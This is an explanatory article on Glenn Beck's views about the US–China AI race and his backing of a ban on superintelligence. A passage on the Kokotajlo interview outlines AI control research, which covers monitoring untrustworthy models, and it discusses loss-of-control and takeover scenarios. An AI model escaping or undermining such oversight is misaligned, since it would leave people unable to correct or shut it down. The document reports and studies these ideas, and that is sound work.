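# Glenn Beck on the US–China AI race and national security

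## Who is Glenn Beck, and what did he say about AI and national rivalry before 2025?

Glenn Beck (born 1964) is an American conservative radio host, author and media owner. His three-hour morning show, *The Glenn Beck Radio Program*, went national in 2002, and more than 400 stations now carry it. In 2008 it had over 6.5 million listeners, which put it fourth among American talk shows. Beck also hosted television programs on CNN's Headline News and then on Fox News, which he left in 2011 to start his own network, TheBlaze. In 2018 TheBlaze merged with CRTV, another conservative broadcaster, to form Blaze Media. His listeners are mostly on the American right, though Beck has been a political independent since 2014.

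In 2025 Beck urged the United States to beat China in artificial intelligence, and that October he signed the Superintelligence Statement, a call for a conditional ban on the most powerful kind of AI. He had been talking to his audience about such AI since 2012, and parts of both positions appear in what he said before 2025.

### The ideas involved

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence, which some writers call artificial superintelligence or ASI, means AI that far exceeds human ability in essentially all intellectual tasks. An excerpt on TheBlaze from one of Beck's books uses a common division of AI into narrow, general and super, where a narrow system handles one kind of job.

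Beck's spoken definitions are looser. TheBlaze's *18 months to dystopia* quotes him describing AGI as "as smart as man is on any given subject" and superintelligence as "thousands of times smarter than the average person on every subject". No scale exists for measuring "thousands of times smarter", but he follows the usual order in placing superintelligence above AGI.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving its own design, so that each version builds a more capable one. If that happened, human researchers would no longer determine how fast AI advances, and it might go from AGI to superintelligence quickly. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, direct or shut down an AI system.

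The China argument is that the United States must not slow or stop AI development, because China would then take the lead. It depends on the assumptions that China would continue whatever the United States did, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast. People who think no government could control a superintelligence have a reason to doubt the second assumption, since it would then matter much less which country built it.

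### "Cowards" and the genie, 2012–2014

Beck made his early case for AI in "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion", the last chapter of his 2012 book *Cowards*. *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, reproduces the text. The forum's readers were surprised, and one suspected a hoax, but the text is real. *Book Review*, a notice of *Cowards* in the right-wing magazine The New American, quotes a sentence from the chapter that matches the wording in the post.

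The chapter opens with an imagined time traveler showing an iPhone to astonished scientists in the England of 1678. It then introduces the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who holds that technology improves exponentially, like compound interest, and who expected a "technological singularity" in 2045. Next it describes an older and more precise idea, the intelligence explosion. If people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AIs, it can improve itself without waiting for human ideas. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, and after enough rounds it becomes smarter than all of humanity together. The chapter correctly explained this process, called recursive self-improvement, to a mass readership a decade before ChatGPT.

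The tone is mostly delighted. Beck's readers were told that if people prepared, the explosion could cure cancer, find clean energy and perhaps end death. A much darker sidebar says that negotiating with machines smarter than humans would be no easier for us than negotiating with us is for chimpanzees, and that every kind of AI that anyone then knew how to build "definitely would not want the same things we do". The citations include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and the sidebar recommends the work of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. So a Beck book had already raised the fear that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals in 2012, and treated it as a technical problem that more research might solve.

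The chapter presents the explosion as inevitable "so long as science itself continues", and warns that "trying to put the genie back in the bottle" would only leave society unprepared. The people it describes as standing in the way were American: politicians, entrenched bureaucrats, and executives whose industries were about to vanish. The chapter says all this has everything to do with national security, yet it names no rival country and describes no race.

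The New American counted 14 writers and seven contributors and researchers behind *Cowards*. Beck was fairly open about working this way. *Who actually wrote “Glenn Beck's” The Overton Window?*, Dimiero's piece for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, cites a newspaper profile in which Beck called that novel "my story" but said that a contributor, Jack Henderson, "put the words down". The AI chapter is therefore weak evidence of Beck's own phrasing or reading, though it is good evidence of what he was willing to publish under his name.

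Beck interviewed Kurzweil on television in late 2012, as his website records in *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil*, and devoted his whole show on 17 January 2013 to the Singularity. "There is nothing stopping it," he told viewers, according to *Glenn* (2013), an article that Kurzweil's press site reposted. He said the government would have to take away all technology to reverse the trend, "and you cannot do that". He also said that there was nothing to fear "as long as we are in control".

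On the same show, Beck argued that bans were useless because technology would have moved on by the time a law passed. His example was the 3D printer. Congress was then considering limits on high-capacity gun magazines, and TheBlaze's *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?* (2013) reports a guest's claim that a printable magazine had been downloaded more than 50,000 times in a week. Beck said the answer "should not and cannot be regulation" and that people had to tame themselves. He compared technology to fire, which is useful if people master it but dangerous if they lose control of it.

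The magazine example is a good argument about files that anyone can copy and print at home. It applies less well to machines that only a few very large companies can afford to build, and Beck did not separate the two cases. He later called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which makes little sense if prohibition is impossible, so he had dropped, or at least qualified, his early belief that nothing could stop the technology.

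He was less relaxed about military uses. In January 2014, after Google had bought eight robotics companies in just over six months, Beck told his television audience that he completely supported the military using "robots and machines and drones when we can". But he asked whether anyone was looking for "the line", and said he saw nobody at Google or in government thinking about the ethics, as TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck explains why Google's strengthening relationship with the military should alarm* (2014) reports.

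### The moon race, 2017

The theme of national rivalry came from Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, the Russian president told schoolchildren in a televised address that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". That line spread worldwide without the sentence before it, which Meyer (2017) also quotes in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. In it, Putin said AI brings "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict".

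According to CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), a commentary from a Washington security think tank, national security leaders in the United States and China increasingly shared Putin's view. The commentary also quoted Elon Musk's reply that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

Beck took up Putin's remark on his radio show later that month. According to TheBlaze (2017), he compared it to John F. Kennedy's September 1962 speech about choosing to go to the Moon. The article names the United States, Russia and China as countries in the new race. "The race now is on," Beck said. He said the world was racing to create a superintelligence that "thinks in a completely alien way and has no human morality".

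It is odd to want to win a race for something that, as Beck described it, might have purposes of its own. The Moon was harmless whoever reached it first, and Kennedy's race could end with a flag and a safe return. TheBlaze's short article records no attempt by Beck to reconcile wanting to win with that description, and he may not have tried to in a radio monologue.

Beck's fear is in his own quoted words, but his wish for America to win is inferred from reports from 2017 of what he said. The statement that America "needs to stay ahead in robot research" is a staff writer's paraphrase, published by Beck's own company, and the Kennedy comparison is also reported rather than quoted. The inference is fairly safe, since someone who invokes the Moon landing probably wants his country to get there first.

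Beck had expressed the same dread two months earlier, on 17 July, when he discussed Musk's warning to American governors that AI was the "biggest risk" to civilization and needed regulation. AI "will not think like us," Beck said in TheBlaze's *How do we train artificial intelligence when society has no moral foundation?* (2017). He did not take up Musk's call for regulation. He worried instead that a society unable to agree on right and wrong had nothing to teach a machine. The missing ingredient was now morals, rather than mathematics as in *Cowards*. On that view, a superintelligence would not be safe merely because Americans had built it.

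Beck also covered the race to develop 5G and quantum technologies. Arthur Herman, a scholar at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, discussed it in a radio interview, along with the threat that a crisis in science and engineering education posed to national security, according to an undated notice from the institute.

### Algorithms, Davos and Dan Hendrycks, 2023–2024

ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and by the following spring Beck sounded much more alarmed. "Wars will be fought with algorithms, and they'll be fought in seconds," he said in remarks published on 19 April in TheBlaze's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate* (2023). He warned that someone who told an AI system to cripple the United States might get step-by-step instructions, and that a system with internet access "will just do it".

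He named no enemy government, and the danger he went on to describe did not depend on an enemy. He warned that an AI might misread a harmless order such as "protect the planet" as "kill all humans", and said, "We have created Frankenstein."

Beck's view of regulation had hardly changed since 2013, but his reason for it had. In 2013 he said regulation could not work because technology outran it. Now, in TheBlaze's paraphrase, he said it would only give the government more power. A ban that cannot work is pointless, but someone who objects only to giving the government more power could still accept a ban if the danger were bad enough. In the meantime, Beck recommended that people stop worshiping technology, rely more on other people, and practice self-control.

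Beck and Haskins (2023) give China a modest place in *Dark Future*, published that July. Justin Haskins, the co-author, was a research fellow at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Their main target was the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, and what they saw as its plan to build social control into new technology. According to *Is the Future Really That Dark?*, a review by the conservative Capital Research Center, they called the Davos model "international fascism" and contrasted it with "national fascism", the authoritarian model of Putin's Russia and Communist China. In the reviewer's summary, they thought the two comparably bad.

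Haskins described competition with China as one of the elite's motives. In an interview with Roth, in *The next phase of the Great Reset may bring a ‘Dark Future’*, he said that some of these people had "a savior complex" and believed that only the ruling class could ensure that the West competed with authoritarian regimes such as China's. Beck may not have put it that way, but Haskins's words show a suspicion among those who produced the book that rivalry with Beijing could be used to justify concentrating power at home. The same suspicion could also apply when AI companies make the China argument.

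Beck's longest conversation about AI risk in these years was probably his interview with Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Musk's company xAI and executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. The Glenn Beck Podcast's *Elon Musk Adviser* (2024) came out on 24 August and ran for 61 minutes. According to the program's summary, Hendrycks said that "by some definitions" AGI already existed and that superintelligence would arrive within the decade. He wished "we had more time" to find the right solution. The two also discussed terrorism, biological weapons and a "handoff" of control over society from humans to machines.

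Two items in that summary bear on rivalry. One is the prospect of an "unshakable totalitarian regime enabled by AI", a phrase quoted without attribution. Such warnings rest on the idea that past tyrannies depended on soldiers, police and clerks who could refuse orders, and that a regime with capable enough machines would need far fewer of them. The summary doesn't link this danger to any country, and it doesn't mention China or any other rival state.

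The other is Hendrycks's claim that natural selection favors AI over humans. In the usual form of the argument, companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI outperform those that hold back, so the cautious ones follow or fall behind, and AI ends up in control without anybody having chosen it. A race between countries is one of the pressures that would drive this. Hendrycks had discussed AI races the previous November on Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a podcast with one segment on preventing autocracy and another on AI races among corporations and militaries. If he made the same case to Beck, then Beck had heard, a year before he signed the Superintelligence Statement, that racing could itself cause people to lose control.

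Beck's next book, *Propaganda Wars*, published on 22 October 2024, also treated another danger as greater than Beijing. He complained that conservatives act as though the worst possible outcome were for America to become like Venezuela, China or Russia. "I wish that were the case," he wrote, in a passage that The Federalist's *Saving America From The Propaganda Industrial Complex* (2024) quotes. He thought a "technocratic hellscape" of AI, government digital currencies and tracking devices, which he said "Davos elites" were designing, would be worse. In that passage he compared what America might become, and did not discuss what would follow if China built the strongest AI first.

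## Why does Beck want America to stay ahead of China in AI?

In 2017 Beck compared AI with the race to the Moon but said little about what America would lose by coming second. He said much more in 2025, when he talked about electricity, weapons and the possibility of one country bombing another's data centers. In 2026 he added Chinese surveillance and espionage. Many of these points came from Eric Schmidt, though some changed when Beck retold them. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology.

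### Electricity

Beck made the electricity argument most fully on 23 April 2025, a few hours before he interviewed President Trump at the White House. In The Glenn Beck Program's *America's Power Grid Crisis Exposed*, a rush transcript of the broadcast, he asks his co-host, Stu Burguiere, whether anyone disputes that America must not lose the AI race, and Burguiere says no. "It's 100 percent universal, we must, must win," Beck replies, and immediately asks where the power will come from.

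So he took the goal as given, because everyone he heard from seemed to share it. But there were dissenters, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI, who had used a TED talk earlier that month to urge AI companies to stop developing systems that act on their own. Schmidt answered at the same conference that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work", according to Coconote's transcript of his talk, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. This is a version of the argument about competition with China that Beck's broadcast started from.

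The case about power is serious because a company with the best chips and engineers can still fall behind if it lacks the electricity to run its chips. Schmidt told Congress on 9 April that companies were planning data centers of 10 gigawatts each, when an average American nuclear plant produces one. Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, also warned that China was investing heavily in both AI and its grid. Beck said the American grid had hardly changed since Franklin Roosevelt's time, and complained that the country had dismantled its coal plants while China was building power plants "like crazy". He wanted Trump to outdo Roosevelt by building nuclear plants, and expected the work to create a great many jobs.

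Beck's main statistic was wrong. He said the technology industry's share of American electricity would rise from 3 percent to 99 percent, and that "we will need 99 percent by 2027".

Schmidt had said something like this. According to the official hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he told members that "many people" thought the industry would go "from 3 percent to 99 percent of total generation". He gave no date, so Beck added the deadline. The estimate Schmidt considered most likely was 29 more gigawatts for data centers by 2027 and another 67 by 2030. Beck repeated those numbers too.

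They add up to 96 gigawatts, far less than 99 percent of American power. Manish Bhatia, an executive at the memory-chip maker Micron, told the same hearing that an extra 128 gigawatts would raise US demand by more than 15 percent. That implies existing demand of at most about 850 gigawatts, of which 96 is roughly 11 percent. Total US generating capacity was around 1,200 gigawatts, and 96 is 8 percent of that. The share of electricity actually generated would be larger, because data centers run day and night and many power plants do not. But even if all 96 gigawatts ran without a break, they would use only about a fifth of the country's annual generation.

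Another witness, former deputy secretary of energy David Turk, cited better numbers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and projected 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Schmidt may have misspoken and meant 9 percent, which would fall inside that range. His written testimony doesn't contain the 99 percent figure. Beck didn't invent the figure, but he read it out next to estimates that contradicted it, and he was still using it three weeks later.

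Beck's argument still holds after the correction. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) reports that Schmidt told the committee the United States had roughly 90 nuclear plants of about a gigawatt each and needed some 90 gigawatts more. That would mean building the equivalent of a second American nuclear fleet within about five years. This is a huge task, though Beck made it sound even larger when he spoke of "hundreds" of nuclear plants.

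Beck's call for nuclear plants doesn't fit his 2027 deadline. In the same broadcast, he said that a nuclear plant takes 25 years to build. By that figure, plants begun in 2025 would open around 2050, long after the shortage he was describing. Schmidt told Congress that the country would probably have to rely mostly on natural gas and renewables. Beck also said that America had to be open to every source of energy, which makes more sense for 2027 than building nuclear plants.

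Trump gave Beck much of what he wanted that same day. The president said that AI companies could build their own power plants and "can use nuclear" if they liked, according to TheBlaze's *Trump's First 100 Days* (2025). Beck told Trump he would be remembered as "the AI president". In July 2026 Trump announced plans to expand nuclear capacity. According to Senate Democrats' transcript of the event, *President Trump Announces Plans to Expand US Nuclear Power Capacity* (2026), reactor developer Matt Loszak told Trump that his company had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction on 4 July and that its target market was data centers. Loszak credited Trump's executive orders, though one newly started reactor falls far short of 96 gigawatts.

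### Military power

Beck interviewed Vice President JD Vance on 15 May 2025. In the transcript, The Glenn Beck Program's *JD Vance*, Beck asks how confident Vance is that America is winning the AI race. Beck had heard both that Chinese AI was "a paper tiger" and that it was far ahead.

Vance thought America was ahead, but TheBlaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'* quotes him as saying that "no one who says we're way ahead should be believed". He put the lead at 12 months, "maybe two years", in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He said that six months was a lifetime in AI, and that if China caught up, America might never have an edge again.

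His reason was military. He was worried about AI that designs new weapons and makes missiles more accurate, while many people, he said, thought of AI as a chatbot that helps students write papers. He asked Beck to imagine the Revolutionary War with M-16 rifles on one side and muskets on the other, and he did not want Americans to have the muskets. The administration's policy was therefore "full pedal to the metal", and it would not follow Europe in regulating AI.

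This argument is missing a step. Muskets and M-16s are nearly two centuries apart, but Vance had just said that America and China were at most two years apart. Armies have often lost a two-year lead and won it back. Such a lead would matter as much as Vance suggested only if AI sped up its own development, so that the leader kept pulling away. Vance didn't explain why that would happen, but Schmidt did, and Beck took up his explanation later that month.

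Beck himself drew a contrast with Europe in his question, saying the Europeans had decided not to lead in AI, "but they will make all the rules". He also tied the race to electricity. "We do lose, if we don't have these power plants," he told Vance, and he repeated that AI companies would need 99 percent of current American power, this time by 2028. Vance called him "a smart guy" and didn't correct the figure.

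Vance offered a doubtful comparison of his own. He said that the United States had far outproduced China in electricity four years earlier and that China now produced about three times as much. China overtook the United States more than a decade before the interview, and in 2024 it generated a little over twice as much. Beck did not correct him. The true history is arguably worse for America than Vance's version, because the country had been behind for years.

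Beck also didn't examine the military argument. He had been warning his audience since 2017 that a superintelligence would think in an alien way, yet he didn't ask Vance whether going "full pedal to the metal" might produce a system that nobody could control. He did press the vice president on other subjects, asking when the White House would get tough about cutting spending. The military case is therefore Vance's, and although Beck gave it a large audience and seems to have agreed with it, he didn't develop it.

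Vance's caution about the size of America's lead has held up better than Trump's confidence. In August 2026 Trump said that America was ahead of China in AI "by a lot", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). But The Next Web's *‘Data centres could be bigger than oil’* noted that, by one measure, China had narrowed the lead to a record low.

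### Bombing the data center

Around the end of May 2025, Beck told listeners that he had watched Schmidt's TED talk over the weekend. In the talk, Schmidt describes how competition over superintelligence could lead to an attack.

Schmidt asked his interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, to play the good guy, while he played the bad guy. Both are trying to build superintelligence, and the good guy is six months ahead. A six-month lag would be tolerable in most industries, but Schmidt said that in this one the outcome depends on how fast each side is improving. A company with 1,000 programmers might create a million AI programmers, which need only electricity and never quit. Through this recursive self-improvement, the leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up. The leader would then have the means to destroy the other side.

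In Schmidt's scenario, the bad guy sees this coming. He tries to steal the leader's code, but the security is too good. He also tries to send in spies and to slow the leader's AI model by tampering with it, but both attempts fail. "What's my next choice?" Schmidt asked. "Bomb your data center." He said that people were already having such conversations "around nuclear opponents", and that some serious people thought a preemptive attack was the only solution. He expected the problem to arrive in about five years.

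In The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, Beck reversed the positions, making America the country that has fallen behind and has to decide whether to bomb a data center. He says Schmidt asked what happens if China gets ahead. "Let's say they're six months ahead of us in super intelligence," Beck says. In his account, stealing the code and hacking the system are impossible, so "the only thing left to do is bomb the data center".

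Schmidt didn't name the countries when he described the scenario at TED, but he fairly clearly meant that the United States was ahead. When he told the story again in June at his organization's AI exhibition in Washington, the rival was about six months behind the United States, according to Goldman (2025) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*.

The reversal changes what the story supports. Beck's version, in which the crisis happens because America was too slow, sounds like a reason to hurry. But in Schmidt's version, the leader gets bombed because it is about to win, so going faster would not protect it and might bring the attack sooner. A very long lead might be safe if the rival had no chance to act before the race was over, but Vance's estimate of one or two years is not obviously long enough.

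Schmidt himself told Congress that it was "crucial that America get there first", because a Chinese superintelligence would change the balance of power in ways nobody could predict. If one side is going to end up with that much power, Americans have good reason to want it to be America. But the bombing scenario is about a different question, how dangerous the race is for both sides, and it would apply equally if the countries were swapped.

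Schmidt also drew a lesson that Beck left out. He recalled Henry Kissinger's view that war with China would probably start by accident, as the First World War grew out of a small event, and said there was still time to talk about the problem. His written testimony called for channels between Washington and Beijing on shared dangers such as bioterrorism and accidental escalation. Goldman also describes a doctrine Schmidt promoted, Mutual AI Malfunction, under which each side could slow the other down.

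Beck also warned that AI would begin improving itself within "six months to a year", and that people might then be unable to unplug it because they wouldn't understand what they were unplugging. Earlier in the same monologue, he had worried whether America would have enough electricity to "even compete".

### The episode of 1 July 2025

The Glenn Beck Program used its starkest language about China in the title of an episode that summer, *If China Wins the AI Race, We're DONE*. The title is poor evidence of what Beck thinks, because the official description doesn't quote him on the subject. It connects the subject with a guest, Justin Haskins, who came on "to discuss the vital need for America to win the AI war against China". The description mostly credits Beck with celebrating America before the Fourth of July, including a list of everyday things that Americans created.

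Haskins co-wrote *Dark Future* and *Propaganda Wars* with Beck, and by then ran an organization called Our Republic. He could argue for beating China and still distrust the elites he had criticized in 2023, since a rivalry can be real even if powerful people exploit it. Beck presumably approved of the segment, but it is unclear whether he would have said "we're done" himself.

### Espionage

In Schmidt's scenario, theft and spying come before bombing because a lead is worth less if the other side can steal it. Beck took up this subject in November 2026 after a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of affairs, including one with a woman whom some accused of spying for China.

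On his show on Friday 13 November, Beck called Huang "a serial mistake maker" and told technology executives to "just rent an American hooker". "Stop with the Asians!" he said. He suggested that the public could pitch in to supply technology companies with white, blonde, blue-eyed prostitutes. In *‘Can You Stop With the Asians?!’*, a report for the media news site Mediaite, Austin (2026) called this an "unhinged screed".

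Beck was probably joking about the prostitutes, but the remark treats being Asian as a sign of working for Beijing. That is insulting, and it is useless as security advice because it would cast suspicion on millions of Americans and miss any spy who is white. Huang is an American born in Taiwan.

Washington restricts which Nvidia chips can go to China, so a foreign agent close to the company's chief executive might learn a great deal about the technology and about ways around the rules. Beck doesn't make this serious point in the remarks Austin quotes. The Daily Bo Snerdley's *Glenn Beck tells tech CEOs to hire American hookers* (2026) says his message is about keeping secrets from Beijing, but that is the site's interpretation. The article also reports that he complained about the harm to Nvidia's shareholders, including ordinary people with retirement accounts.

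Huang disputes that the woman was a Chinese asset, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, ten days after Beck's broadcast. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no risk to national security.

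## Why did Beck back a ban on superintelligence, and how did he answer the objection that China would win?

Beck argues for racing China because of what it might do with powerful AI, but he backs a ban on superintelligence because he thinks nobody could control it, whichever country built it. He raised the objection that China would keep going with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Tegmark gave nearly all of the answer. Beck agreed, restated it in his own words and asked his listeners to sign the institute's statement.

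### Who would control it?

Some of Beck's alarm in 2025 came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Beck interviewed him on a Monday, according to the rush transcript, *Former OpenAI Researcher WARNS of “Reckless Race” for AI Control*. The interview took place no later than 21 April, because Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025) covered it on Thursday the 24th. Kokotajlo called the AI race reckless, though he was talking about companies rather than countries. On 23 April, after the interview, Beck told his audience that everyone agreed America must win the AI race.

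Kokotajlo had given up millions of dollars in OpenAI equity. He told Beck that the company had set up a team to work out how people could control AI smarter than themselves, and had said it would give the team 20 percent of its computing power. As far as he knew, the company never came close to giving the team that much.

Kokotajlo also said that some of the people behind DeepMind and OpenAI believed early on that superintelligence could kill everyone. They reasoned that somebody would build it anyway, so it should be good people like themselves, and OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind to be those people. The objection that China would win rests on the same reasoning, with China in place of a rival lab. By Kokotajlo's account, the reasoning led to one more competitor, whose most worried employees then tended to leave.

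Beck asked Kokotajlo who would end up in charge. Beck liked Elon Musk's company best because of Musk's support for free speech, but he said of Musk, "I don't even trust him", and he trusted the government even less. Kokotajlo answered "probably no one", and guessed that if anyone did, it would be a chief executive or president.

Beck compared human safeguards to a baby gate, which a parent steps over. Kokotajlo described two kinds of safety research. Control research tries to keep an untrustworthy AI in check by limiting its access, monitoring it and using copies of it as watchers. Alignment research tries to give the AI good values so that nobody needs to restrain it. Kokotajlo thought a couple of hundred people worked on these problems. Beck said that both approaches "sound like they won't work". His comparison leaves out the fact that people design the AI, which alignment research depends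 on.

Beck sounded more frightened in July. On July 9, eight days after his episode *If China Wins the AI Race, We're DONE*, Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. In Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), Beck says the model is "like an alien life form", speaks of "Pandora's box", and warns that the step from AGI to superintelligence "could be overnight".

Beck exaggerated the system's abilities when he said it scored "100% on any test for any field". The same article gives its score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, as 16.2 percent. Whatever the scores, he feared that nobody could predict what such a system would do, or "how it will view us when we are ants to its intellect". The company that had frightened him was American and belonged to the technologist he had distrusted least in April.

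Beck is also afraid of what Americans might do with AI that they can control. He told Allie Beth Stuckey, another host on his network, that today's combination of surveillance, data harvesting and AI would have been "horrendous" in Hitler's hands. "If we go dark," he went on, "we will make the Germans look like rookies". Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026) reported the conversation on 30 May 2026 without giving the date of the broadcast, so it is better evidence of what Beck thought after signing the Superintelligence Statement than of what led him to sign. A ban on superintelligence would not remove this danger, because the tools already exist, and beating China would not remove it either.

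### What Beck signed

The Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025. Its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, but the institute's newsletter from that autumn, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, confirms the October launch.

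The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead.

An introductory note defines superintelligence in the usual way, as AI that would do much better than every human at "essentially all cognitive tasks". The dangers it lists include national security risks, lost freedoms and possible human extinction. The press release uses a looser definition, with "most cognitive tasks" in place of "essentially all", so a ban based on it would also cover less capable systems.

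The Statement doesn't mention China or any other country. It doesn't say who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would enforce it, or how one government could check that another was complying. It also doesn't say which country's public must agree before the ban can end. If only Americans must agree, Beijing has no say in when it ends. If people everywhere must agree, someone has to find out what the Chinese public really thinks without a free vote there.

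Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, complained mainly about the lack of a plan. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said that no concrete version of the policy would feel nice to sign, and he feared that it would require a global body with enormous power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor rules are far easier to carry out. On China, Ball has the stronger argument, because a country can ban child labor whatever its neighbors do, but a ban on superintelligence fails if one country breaks it.

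Kokotajlo, who also signed, called the Statement basically common sense and agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal. Mowshowitz, another signatory, thought its purpose was to let people who oppose superintelligence find out how many others do, and that they could work out a plan afterward.

The Statement would not restrict ordinary AI, and it is more limited than the institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed the Statement, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense", which is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". Mowshowitz pointed out that critics who think superintelligence is many years away should expect to lose little from the policy until then. Beck does not think it is that far off. If superintelligence could follow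 AGI overnight, and Grok 4 was one of the last steps to AGI, the ban would soon affect the most advanced American companies.

Beck's name was among the first on the list, near those of AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Rice and Mullen had spent years worrying about foreign rivals, and evidently did not think that signing meant surrendering to one.

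The Reuters report by Dastin, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, described Bannon's support as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right, when people with Silicon Valley ties held influential posts under Trump. Neither Bannon nor Beck immediately answered a request for comment. The Statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October, and the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 by mid-2026.

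### The poll behind it

The institute released a poll at about the same time. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description added that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

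About 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superintelligence under current conditions. This included 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it, while the rest would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent were content for development to continue, and 16 percent held views in between. On advanced AI more generally, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, which was also the most popular approach among Republicans.

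The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 5 percent of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". In the press release, Tegmark restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he told Beck that fewer than 5 percent wanted one. This overstates the finding, because the other 95 percent include people who were unsure and people happy for companies to proceed in the normal course of business. When the pollsters asked about each approach separately, 39 percent of daily AI users supported unrestricted development.

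In the same poll, 59 percent said "competing with other countries" was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said the risk that it would become impossible to control was a good reason not to. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have seen good reasons on both sides, as Beck does.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Beck interviewed Tegmark on the day of the launch and told listeners that the Statement had come out "a couple of hours ago". The rush transcript, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, is rough and renders the drug thalidomide as "a town called Solidify". Blaze Media also published an article about the conversation, with cleaner quotations.

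Beck raised China himself. After reading out the Statement, he asked whether anyone could stop superintelligence at all. "China is rushing towards it," he said. "We're rushing towards it." He described two countries running toward the same danger. This is not quite the objection that China would win, because he didn't say that America would lose if it stopped.

Tegmark began by citing a 2017 essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. Tegmark asked who had consulted ordinary people about merging with machines. "Nobody," said Beck, who had long been suspicious of elites with plans for everyone else. Beck then returned to his question: "The race though is on. So how do you stop it?"

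Tegmark first responded that AI companies' lobbyists want people to believe that nobody can stop superintelligence, much as an invading army wants its victims to think resistance is pointless. Beck didn't mention that his own 2012 book had called the intelligence explosion inevitable. Tegmark offered human cloning as a counterexample. He said it could have made a lot of money, but people around the world decided that it risked a loss of control over the human species, and the stigma became so strong that it didn't happen.

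Beck asked whether someone in China had already cloned a human. Tegmark said yes, and that the Chinese government had sent the man to jail. They were almost certainly talking about He Jiankui, who had edited embryos rather than cloned anyone. He announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case still shows that China punished a scientist for crossing a line that other countries also recognized, though only after the girls had been born.

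Tegmark then gave his main answer, which goes like this:

1. Nobody would be able to control a superintelligence, so the country that built one would lose power along with everyone else.
2. America and China are therefore in two races at once. They compete for economic, military and technological dominance, using tools they can control. They are also competing to be first to build something that would take power from both of them and might wipe out humanity. Tegmark called this a "suicide race".
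3. The Chinese Communist Party prizes control, so it will not let some "oddball" in China build a thing that ends human control.
4. Both governments thus have a selfish reason to refuse superintelligence, and can go on competing in other ways.

Beck's model was the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for dominance, and America won, but neither attacked the other with nuclear weapons. They didn't need to trust each other, because each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide and that the other knew it too. Both sides did keep building the weapons, so in this comparison building superintelligence corresponds to using a bomb rather than making one.

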